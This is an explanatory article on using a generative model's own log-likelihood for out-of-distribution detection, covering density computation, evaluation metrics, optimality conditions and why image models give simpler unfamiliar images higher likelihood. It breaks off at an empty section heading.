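# The model's own log-likelihood versus other scores for out-of-distribution detection

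## What does it mean to use a model's own log-likelihood as a detection score?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Detection is needed because a trained network returns an output for any input of the right shape, even one very unlike its training data. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier that receives a limb radiograph uploaded by mistake. The classifier's fifteen outputs are all for chest findings, and it will produce a probability for each of them even if the image shows a knee. An OOD detector can hold the image back for a person to review.

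A knee image among chest images is easy for people to spot. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic shift, because the input shows a kind of thing absent from the training data. In a covariate shift, the kind of thing is familiar but its appearance has changed, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Detecting either shift is different from detecting classifier errors, since a classifier can label an unusual input correctly and can also mislabel an ordinary one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that OOD detection concerns only where inputs come from, not how well the classifier predicts their labels.

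### The threshold rule

Most detectors compute one number for the input, the detection score, and compare it with a threshold. Anyone who has a generative model already has a candidate for that number. A generative model learns the distribution of the data themselves, usually in order to produce new examples, and many such models can also compute a probability density p(x) for any input x. The logarithm of that density is the log-likelihood. Using it as the detection score with nothing added, the plain likelihood, gives the rule

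flag x as OOD if log p(x) < λ

where λ is a threshold set on ID data. With 1,000 ID inputs held out from training, one can sort their log-likelihoods and place λ just above the fiftieth lowest. About 5% of later ID inputs will then set off a false alarm. No labels and no OOD examples enter the procedure, which is much of its attraction: Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, point to tissue images in pathology, where labels require experts and are often out of reach. The procedure controls only one of the two possible errors, though. How many OOD inputs slip past λ depends on which ones turn up, and the ID data contain no information about that.

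Researchers usually trace the rule in neural-network work to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. He tested the idea on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) describe his proposal as fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever the density is low enough, since the predictor probably saw too few examples there. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) recount in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop also justified the rule using decision theory,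 assuming that novel inputs spread evenly over a region of the input space.

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the "normal" states of a system and used a threshold on novelty to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), surveying such methods in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, list the one-sided density threshold among the most common ways to find outliers. This threshold flags inputs with abnormally low density but not those with abnormally high density.

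*FlowGuard* (2026) still uses the score in this form to protect intrusion detectors in energy systems. Attackers try to copy these detectors by sending them synthetic queries. The system sets an accepted range of likelihoods from legitimate validation queries and flags any query that falls below it. According to the paper, one has to check that out-of-distribution inputs get lower likelihoods for the data and model at hand before relying on low likelihood to detect them.

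### How a model yields log p(x)

Model families differ in whether they give the log-likelihood exactly, approximately or not at all.

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and predicts each one from those before it. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

PixelCNN, the autoregressive image model that appears most often in this literature, outputs a distribution over the possible values of each pixel, given the earlier pixels. The sum of the log-probabilities of the values that actually occur is the image's exact log-likelihood under the model. A value that the network gave probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, so badly predicted pixels lower the total more.

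A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a vector z of the same length, trained so that z follows a simple distribution, nearly always a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

The first term is the density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. A one-dimensional example shows why it is needed. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.5, and the flow z = 2x maps them to a standard Gaussian. At x = 0, the standard Gaussian has density 0.40 and the stretch factor is 2, so the product is 0.80, the correct peak density of the data. Without the volume term, the result would be half that.

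For an image, dz/dx is a matrix with thousands of rows and columns, and computing the determinant of a general matrix that size takes too much computation. Glow, the flow used in many experiments on OOD detection, avoids this by using coupling layers. Each layer copies half of the numbers unchanged, then scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a neural network computes from the copied half. This makes the layer's matrix triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

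With a variational autoencoder (VAE) the exact value is out of reach. A VAE generates an image by drawing a short vector z from a Gaussian and decoding it, with some noise, into x. To get p(x) one would have to integrate over every z that might have produced x, and nobody can compute that integral. A second network, the encoder, therefore outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the vectors likely to have produced this x, which leads to a lower bound:

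log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from the encoder's vectors. The KL term, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, grows as the encoder's output for x departs from the Gaussian that the model samples from. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, warn that the gap between the bound and the true value may be large. For a detector, it would be worse if the gap varied between inputs, because the bound could then rank two inputs in a different order than the likelihood does.

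Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data at many noise levels. Their training objective also yields only a bound, but there is a second route. From the network's estimate of the noise one can compute an estimate of ∇ log pₜ(x), the direction in which the density of the noisy data at noise level t rises fastest. (The literature calls this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a detection score.) The gradient goes into the probability-flow differential equation:

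dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)

Here f and g describe the noising process: f moves the data steadily, typically shrinking them toward zero, and g sets how much noise comes in. Solving the equation from t = 0 to t = 1 carries an image along a smooth path to a point in Gaussian noise, with no randomness on the way. Writing F for the right-hand side, the log-likelihood is

log p₀(x(0)) = log p₁(x(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·F(x(t), t) dt

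Like the formula for flows, this one adds a Gaussian term and a volume term, but here the volume change accumulates along the path. In practice, a numerical solver takes many small steps and at each one uses random vectors to estimate the sum of derivatives in ∇·F instead of computing it in full. Järve and colleagues therefore describe the "exact" likelihood as exact only up to an accuracy that depends on how much computation is used.

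Generative adversarial networks learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They provide no usable likelihood, so the rule cannot be applied to them. For every family, "exact" refers to the model's density, which may not resemble the true distribution of the data.

### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of images are awkward to read, since they run to thousands and grow with the size of the image. Papers usually convert them to bits per dimension:

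BPD = −log₂ p(x) / n

where n counts the numbers in the input, three per pixel for a colour image. The minus sign reverses the direction, so a lower BPD means a higher likelihood. An uncompressed image spends 8 bits on each number, which gives a sense of scale: a model at 4 BPD could in principle compress its images to half their size.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on a set of small colour photographs with n = 3,072 and measured 3.464 BPD on held-out photographs from the same set. That is about 10,640 bits per image, or a natural log-likelihood near −7,380. A difference of only 0.01 BPD, over 3,072 dimensions, changes the density by a factor of nearly two billion. The training photographs scored slightly better, at 3.386 BPD, so the threshold λ has to be set on held-out data. If it were set on the training images, too many new ID images would fall below it.

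None of these figures is the probability of an image. A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, and its value at a single point can exceed 1. Pixel values are whole numbers, but a flow needs continuous ones, so Nalisnick and colleagues added a little random noise to the pixels during training. This brings the model's output closer to a true probability for each pixel value.

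### Scoring the scorer

Researchers compare detectors by scoring a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measuring how well the scores separate the two sets. They mostly use two summary numbers for this.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a randomly drawn ID input and a randomly drawn OOD input in the right order, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the score tends to rank the pair in the wrong order. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

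Suppose five ID inputs have log-likelihoods of −100, −104, −107, −111 and −125, and five OOD inputs have −102, −118, −130, −142 and −150. The OOD input at −102 scores below only one ID input (−100), the one at −118 scores below four, and the other three score below all five. The ID input therefore scores higher in 1 + 4 + 15 = 20 of the 25 possible ID–OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the log-likelihood, the density and the negated BPD all give the same value.

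FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of ID inputs, which here means all five, so λ is −125. Two of the five OOD inputs, at −102 and −118, score above this threshold, so FPR95 is 40%. If accepting four ID inputs were enough, λ could rise to −111, and only one OOD input would pass, for a rate of 20%. The lowest ID score therefore doubles the false positive rate. In a test set of 10,000 images, no single image has that much influence, but FPR95 still depends on the low end of the ID scores, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs.

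Papers differ on which class they call positive, so their FPR95 figures may not be comparable. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, and *In or Out?* (2023) treat ID as positive, which leads to the definition of FPR95 above. Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score also changes, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, flagging the OOD input at −102 also flags four of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 80%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, labels OOD as positive but still sets its threshold where 95% of the ID data pass.

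### The datasets

Six image collections recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs in a hundred other classes | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Resized to match its partner |
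| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey |

"Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN" means that the generative model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, the ID scores come from CIFAR-10's separate test images, and the OOD scores come from SVHN. Reversing the pair is a different experiment because it uses a different model. The two datasets in a pair share a format because a flow accepts only inputs of the length it was built for, and because log-likelihoods of images of different sizes would not be comparable. Pairs also differ in difficulty. CIFAR-100 serves as a "near" OOD set for CIFAR-10, since both consist of small photographs of animals and objects, whereas SVHN's digits look nothing like either. These tests stand in for deployment, where OOD inputs do not all come from a single dataset.

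### What the rival scores add

Jaziri and colleagues sort detectors by whether their evidence comes from a classifier's outputs, its internal features or a generative model. For someone who already has a generative model and its log p(x), it is more useful to ask what else each alternative requires.

Some scores correct the log-likelihood without needing a second model. A corrected likelihood score adjusts log p(x), for instance by adding a measure of the image's complexity, because complex images tend to get lower likelihoods. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues also uses a single model. It flags inputs whose log-likelihood is too far above or below the training-set average, so it can catch the unusually high likelihoods that the one-sided rule misses.

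Other scores require additional models or training. Choi and colleagues train an ensemble of generative models and combine their likelihoods. Ren and colleagues train a second model on perturbed copies of the data and take the ratio of the two likelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues show the model a set of stand-in outliers during training, a method called outlier exposure. These scores overlap with the corrections, since Ren's ratio is itself a correction that requires a second model.

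Other methods keep the model but compute a different score from it. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) send an input through a flow and test whether the resulting vector looks like Gaussian noise. Jaziri and colleagues record several statistics while a diffusion model removes noise from the input. DiffPath, a method by Heng and colleagues, measures how fast the path of the probability-flow equation changes and how sharply it bends.

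The remaining option is to change the input and keep the same score. An encoder, here a network already trained on images, turns each image into a shorter vector of learned features, called its representation. Ding et al. and Järve et al. each train a diffusion model on these vectors and apply the plain threshold rule to the representation's log-likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models can give out-of-distribution inputs higher likelihood than in-distribution ones, a result known as likelihood inversion. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Bomatter and colleagues call these likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" and look for another score, while Ding and colleagues hold that likelihood is "not inherently flawed" and blame computing it in pixel space. Duarte and colleagues write that even a perfect estimate of the density cannot guarantee good detection.

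## Why might the plain likelihood be the best available score?

A generative model provides only the density of the ID inputs. Detection also depends on the density of the OOD inputs, which is unknown. The theoretical case for the plain likelihood is that, under one assumption about the OOD density, ignoring it does not make detection worse.

### The best possible score

Suppose one knew both densities exactly, p_ID(x) and p_OOD(x). The best detection score would then be their ratio,

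r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

and one would flag the inputs where it is high. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Fix any false-alarm rate, meaning the share of ID inputs that a rule flags. Among all rules with that rate, the one that thresholds r(x) catches the largest share of OOD inputs.

If we divide the input space into many small cells, flagging a cell catches the OOD inputs in it but also raises false alarms on the ID inputs there. r(x) is the ratio of catches to false alarms. The best way to catch OOD inputs under a fixed limit on false alarms is therefore to flag cells in descending order of r(x) until reaching the limit.

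Paplhám and colleagues point out that this optimality extends to the usual metrics. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate. The ratio's curve is at least as high as any other score's at every point, so its AUROC is at least as large. No other score can beat the ratio on FPR95 either.

The ratio also puts inputs in the same order as the probability that they are OOD. If a share α of all incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

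P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · 1/r(x))

which rises with r(x) whatever α is. Ranking inputs therefore requires no guess about how common OOD inputs are, though choosing a sensible threshold may.

### From the ratio to the likelihood

Järve and colleagues ask when a detector that sees only p_ID can match the ratio. For AUROC, the plain likelihood is optimal if it orders inputs as the ratio does. That requires the ratio to be a function of p_ID alone:

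r(x) = g(p_ID(x))

Multiplying both sides by p_ID(x) gives

p_OOD(x) = p_ID(x) · g(p_ID(x))

The right-hand side depends on x only through p_ID(x), so p_OOD must be constant on every level set of p_ID. This means that any two inputs with the same ID density must also have the same OOD density.

The simplest density that meets this condition is a constant. If p_OOD(x) = c wherever p_ID is positive, then

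log r(x) = log c − log p_ID(x)

The unknown constant c shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Ranking inputs by low log-likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by high likelihood ratio, and no other score has a higher AUROC.

Besides being constant on the level sets of p_ID, the ratio p_OOD/p_ID = g(p_ID) must decrease as p_ID rises. If it increases instead, the plain likelihood ranks inputs in reverse order. The OOD inputs do not have to be uniform. Their density may even be highest where the ID density is highest, provided that it grows proportionally more slowly than p_ID.

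The core of the result predates 2025. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* already assumed that novelties are evenly spread, and Scott and Blanchard's *Novelty detection* (2009) noted that thresholding the ID density is optimal if the novelties have constant density. Järve and colleagues add the statement about AUROC and the level-set condition.

### A one-dimensional example

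Suppose the ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the model has learned it perfectly. The density falls with distance from 0, so the plain likelihood flags inputs far from 0 on either side. Each level set is a pair of points, x and −x. Its AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input lies farther from 0 than a random ID input.

If ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution and OOD inputs are spread uniformly over [−5, 5], the likelihood ranks inputs by their distance from 0. The OOD distances are uniform between 0 and 5, so an ID input at distance d ranks correctly against a share 1 − d/5 of the OOD inputs. The average ID distance is √(2/π), about 0.80, which gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.80/5 = 0.84. Another score could improve on this only negligibly, by using the fact that the fewer than one in a million inputs beyond ±5 are all ID. The AUROC is still well below 1 because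 many OOD inputs land where the ID inputs are.

If the OOD inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the AUROC is (2/π)·arctan(s), which is about 0.06 for s = 0.1. Dividing an OOD input by s gives a standard normal number, like the ID inputs. That number and an ID input are the coordinates of a point in the plane whose direction from the origin is uniformly random. The OOD input is farther from 0 than the ID input exactly when this direction is within an angle arctan(s) of the rescaled OOD input's axis, which happens with probability (2/π)·arctan(s).

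| OOD inputs | AUROC, plain likelihood | AUROC, best possible | OOD caught at 5% false alarms, plain likelihood | OOD caught at 5% false alarms, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−5, 5] | 0.84 | 0.84 | 61% | 61% |
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 33% | 33% |
| Normal, mean 2, s.d. 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 52% | 64% |
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0% | 47% |

In the last row, p_OOD is constant on every level set because x and −x are equally likely, but the ratio is highest at 0 and falls outwards, so the best score flags inputs close to 0. The plain likelihood ranks inputs in the reverse order, which makes it the worst possible score for this pair, although the same score from the same model is the best possible one in the first row.

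The narrow normal example comes from Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022). With s = 0.1, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for ID inputs and −0.92 for OOD inputs. They stress that the higher average for OOD inputs is "expected behaviour" and follows from basic probability. More training data or a larger network would not help, since the density in the example is already exact.

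The third row breaks the level-set condition because the points 2 and −2 have the same ID density, but the OOD density is about 3,000 times higher at 2. A score based on p_ID alone gives both points the same value. This loses some accuracy, but the result is still usable, so breaking the condition does not always produce an inversion.

"Best" here means only best at telling which distribution an input came from. Paplhám and colleagues tested a one-dimensional regression problem with a uniform OOD density. They compared the 20% of inputs that the optimal ratio flags with the 20% on which the predictor has the largest expected error. The overlap was at most 1% of the two sets combined. The ratio flagged inputs in regions with little training data, while the largest errors came from noisy labels in a region with plenty of training data.

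### How believable is an even spread?

Taken literally, the assumption that outliers are spread evenly is hard to defend for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values is static, with every pixel independent of its neighbours, unlike a picture of a house number or a face. Scott and Blanchard call the circumstances in which the density threshold is optimal "extremely unlikely" and warn that it can do arbitrarily badly when novelties are far from uniform and overlap with the ID inputs. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs.

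Zhang and Wischik find it entirely reasonable to use p(x) to test whether an input is an outlier, meaning that it would be rare among ID inputs. They treat deciding between two distributions as a different task, because inputs from the second may not be rare under the first. On their account, the plain likelihood is a likelihood ratio with a constant denominator, and several of the corrected scores are ratios with a better-chosen denominator.

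Defenders of the plain likelihood can reply that every detector has to assume something. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly from ID data alone. Many rivals also assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly, but less openly. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most detectors based on distance in feature space estimate the ID density and so also treat OOD inputs as uniform. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) traces the assumption to classic methods such as the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. If the assumption is implausible, that is as much a problem for these methods as for the likelihood.

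The reply is much weaker when we have some evidence about the OOD inputs. With a sample of them, we can train an ordinary classifier to separate them from ID inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the ideal classifier ranks inputs by the ratio itself, without a density model. But this classifier is optimal only for OOD inputs like those in its training sample. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reports that estimating the ID region directly should in theory beat classifying against uniform noise, but that this intuition did not carry over to deep image detectors trained against natural images.

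Scott and Blanchard need even less, only an unlabelled sample of the inputs that arrive in use. If a share π of that sample is OOD and p_mix is the density of the whole sample, then

p_mix(x) / p_ID(x) = (1 − π) + π · r(x)

The left side increases with r(x), so a classifier trained to separate the clean ID data from the unlabelled mixture approximates the optimal ranking without any labelled OOD inputs. A small π makes the learning harder. With π = 0 the two samples have the same distribution and the result can be arbitrary, so Scott and Blanchard add a few uniformly distributed points to the mixture. If the mixture contains no real novelties, those points make the method default to the density threshold. The uniform assumption here is a default for when there is no evidence, which seems better justified than the claim that real OOD inputs are uniform.

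### What simplicity is worth

The plain likelihood has practical advantages that do not depend on OOD inputs being evenly spread. It needs no labels or OOD data, has no settings beyond the threshold, and can be computed with one evaluation of one model.

A false-alarm rate fixed on ID data alone is the easiest advantage to overrate, because every score has it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from any score that is low for suspicious inputs. They compute it on n ID inputs held out from training and assign a new input x the value

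u(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1)

For a new ID input, the probability that u(x) is at most 0.05 is at most 5%. With n = 999, an input that scores above only 24 of the held-out inputs gets u = 0.025, and the rule flags it. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so the guarantee also holds for a corrected likelihood or a classifier's confidence. It would hold for a random score too, but that score would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the theory to some scores that adapt to the data.

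Bates and colleagues add that the guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, so one unlucky set can give a higher rate. For a continuous score and a 5% target, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with 999 held-out inputs and 2.2 points with 99. They offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen fraction of held-out sets, but it can detect fewer OOD inputs. Even when the false-alarm rate is controlled, most of the alarms that reviewers see can be false. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a 5% rate produces about 495 false alarms, nearly five times the number of OOD inputs.

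The plain likelihood has no detection settings to tune, which is a more distinctive advantage. Many detectors that process a trained classifier's outputs or internal features have parameters that researchers tune on a separate set of OOD images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading detectors of this kind after tuning them on different image sets from the OpenOOD benchmark, using two classifier networks. FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. A published comparison may therefore partly reflect which OOD images the researchers had available.

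Their remedy needs no outside OOD data, but it takes more work. They retrain the classifier without some of the classes, tune the detector to recognise the missing ones, and repeat this for several random choices of classes. For detectors with many parameters, this worked better than simpler substitutes, such as tuning on images of random noise. For detectors with few parameters, it worked about as well. Other scores can therefore also do without OOD data if one has class labels and enough compute to train several networks.

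Using the likelihood still requires someone to choose the density model's architecture and training schedule. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, apply the plain threshold rule to a normalizing flow and call it the "simple likelihood test". For each method in their main comparison, including the flow, they chose the single configuration with the highest average AUROC across the benchmark datasets. Computing that AUROC requires labelled anomalies. Choosing the configuration with the highest log-likelihood on held-out ID data would avoid this requirement, but the model that fits ID data most closely may not be the best at separating OOD inputs.

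How much extra computation the plain likelihood requires depends on the model family and on which models the user already runs. A flow needs one pass, whereas Järve and colleagues' diffusion model took 50 solver steps per input. Anyone who runs a classifier can use its highest class probability as a detection score, with no OOD data, tuning or extra pass through a network. Training the classifier requires class labels, but its owner already has those and would have to add a generative model to use the likelihood. For someone who already has a generative model, the closest alternatives are other scores computed from it. The typicality test needs no labels or OOD data and reuses the same log-likelihood, so the plain likelihood has almost no advantage over it in simplicity.

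## Why do image models give some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood?

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether modern generative models could serve as the density model in Bishop's proposal. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs and computed log-likelihoods for SVHN's house numbers. SVHN's images received higher log-likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images, the opposite of what they expected. SVHN averaged 2.389 bits per dimension (BPD) and CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464, where lower BPD means higher likelihood. The gap is about 2,290 nats per image (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In histograms of the individual log-likelihoods, the SVHN distribution as a whole lay further to the right, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference.

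Other pairs of datasets showed the same effect. Glow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST's digits a higher likelihood (1.833 BPD) than FashionMNIST's own test images (2.958 BPD). Trained on CelebA, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN. Trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, it gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE also gave higher likelihoods to MNIST when trained on FashionMNIST, and to SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, as the threshold rule requires.

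Several simple explanations failed. The likelihood curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. The volume term doesn't fully explain the result either. SVHN's density in the Gaussian noise space was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, and its higher volume term more than made up for the difference, but a version of Glow trained with the same volume term for every input still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Among the inputs tested, images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 BPD.

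Better generative models have not removed the inversion. Ding and colleagues found it in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues found it in flow-matching models, which learn a velocity field that carries noise to data and are among the strongest current image generators. Their CIFAR-10 model reached an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN, while their SVHN model reached 0.980 against CIFAR-10. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.026 and 0.997 for ResFlow, another type of flow. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in speech models used to detect mispronounced sounds.

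### Data that sit inside other data

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result through pixel variances. Around its peak a log-density curves downward, so inputs that stay near the centre score higher on average than inputs that spread out. If the two datasets share a mean x₀, a second-order expansion gives

E_OOD[log p] − E_ID[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)}

where Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix. When the curvature is negative, a smaller OOD variance makes the right side positive. For the fixed-volume Glow, the curvature is negative whatever weights training arrives at, so the variances alone decide the sign. Summed over pixel positions, SVHN's variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, and CIFAR-10's are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. The means are close. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The account also makes a prediction that the researchers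 could check: pulling every pixel towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood. It did, for both datasets.

The expansion is accurate only near x₀, and the argument about the sign applies only to the fixed-volume model. Pixel variance is also a crude measure, because it doesn't capture how well one pixel predicts the next. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves their variance unchanged but turns the picture into something close to static.

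Results from Bomatter and colleagues suggest that predictability also matters. They damaged CIFAR-10's test photographs in nineteen ways, all of them covariate shifts, and tested whether the plain likelihood could separate the damaged versions from the originals.

| Damage to the photograph | AUROC, plain likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, speckle or impulse noise | 1.00 |
| Snow | 0.69 |
| Defocus or motion blur | 0.26 |
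| Gaussian or zoom blur | 0.20 |
| Altered contrast | 0.19 |

Image models give blurred images a higher likelihood than familiar ones because blur makes pixels easier to predict. Likelihood does work for detecting noisy images, since noise makes pixels harder to predict and so lowers the score.

### What an average log-likelihood is made of

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains both effects with one identity, which uses entropy and KL divergence. The entropy H of a distribution is the average negative log-density of its samples under the distribution itself, and varied, detailed data have high entropy. The divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over samples from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution.

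Take OOD inputs with true density p_OOD and score them with the model's density p. Adding and subtracting log p_OOD inside the average gives

E_OOD[log p] = E_OOD[log p_OOD] − E_OOD[log p_OOD − log p] = −H(OOD) − KL(OOD‖p)

The same steps apply to ID inputs. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

E_ID[log p] − E_OOD[log p] = KL(OOD‖p) − KL(ID‖p) + H(OOD) − H(ID)

The threshold rule needs the left side to be positive. KL(OOD‖p) measures how badly the model fits the OOD data, and it always helps. KL(ID‖p) is the model's error on its own data. It always hurts, and it is the only one of the four terms that training sets out to reduce. The entropies belong to the datasets, so no amount of training changes them. On average, then, the ranking inverts when

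H(ID) − H(OOD) > KL(OOD‖p) − KL(ID‖p)

that is, when the OOD data are simpler than the ID data by more than the model's extra misfit on them. Even a perfect model, with KL(ID‖p) = 0, can satisfy this, as the narrow normal example showed.

A model with density p can serve as a data compression code that encodes an input x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. In the formula, entropy is the shortest average length that any code can reach for a source, and the KL term is the extra length from using a code built for another source. A code built for photographs uses extra bits on house numbers, but house numbers can be encoded in so few bits that their total is still lower than that of photographs.

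The identity also explains why the effect is one-sided. With a perfect model, the OOD data can have the higher average log-likelihood only if H(ID) > H(OOD), since KL(OOD‖p) cannot be negative. If the two datasets swap roles and the model is again perfect, the entropy difference becomes positive and both remaining terms favour the right order, so the inversion cannot occur in both directions.

### The identity in numbers

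Suppose the ID data are a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image has, and the model is perfect. The OOD data are Gaussian with the same mean but standard deviation s = 0.5 in every dimension. Then

- KL(OOD‖p) = 3,072 · ½(s² − 1 − ln s²) ≈ +977 nats
- KL(ID‖p) = 0
- H(OOD) − H(ID) = 3,072 · ln s ≈ −2,129 nats

The sum is −1,152, so OOD inputs score about 1,152 nats higher on average. A direct calculation gives the same result. The log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 3,072 for ID inputs and 768 for OOD inputs, and half the difference is 1,152.

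If scores vary widely, their average doesn't show how individual inputs compare. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an OOD input scores higher than an ID one. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the OOD log-likelihood minus the ID log-likelihood for a randomly drawn pair of inputs. If μ is positive, the OOD input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ is about 40, so OOD inputs score higher at least 99.8% of the time and the AUROC is below 0.002. With the same ID and OOD standard deviations, the AUROC in one dimension is 0.30. It is much lower in the example's 3,072 dimensions because μ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while σ grows only with its square root.

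If KL(OOD‖p) is large enough, the model gives OOD data a lower likelihood than ID data. If the OOD data also had a different mean, KL(OOD‖p) would rise by half the squared length of the shift, measured in ID standard deviations. To cancel the 1,152 nats, each of the 3,072 coordinates would have to shift by 0.87 ID standard deviations.

Detectors built on diffusion models often replace the likelihood with the denoising error. They add noise to the input, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result lies from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that the average gap in this error splits in the same way. One part is a mismatch that is never negative. The other is the difference in how uncertain an ideal denoiser for each dataset would remain about the clean input, and it can have either sign. In the Gaussian example, with signal and noise mixed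 in equal parts, the squared error per coordinate is 0.50 for ID inputs and 0.31 for OOD inputs. The mismatch adds 0.11 to the OOD error, but an ideal denoiser's error is 0.30 lower for the OOD data than for the ID data. Real models show a related weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restores noised texture images accurately, although it never trained on them.

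### How far entropy explains real images

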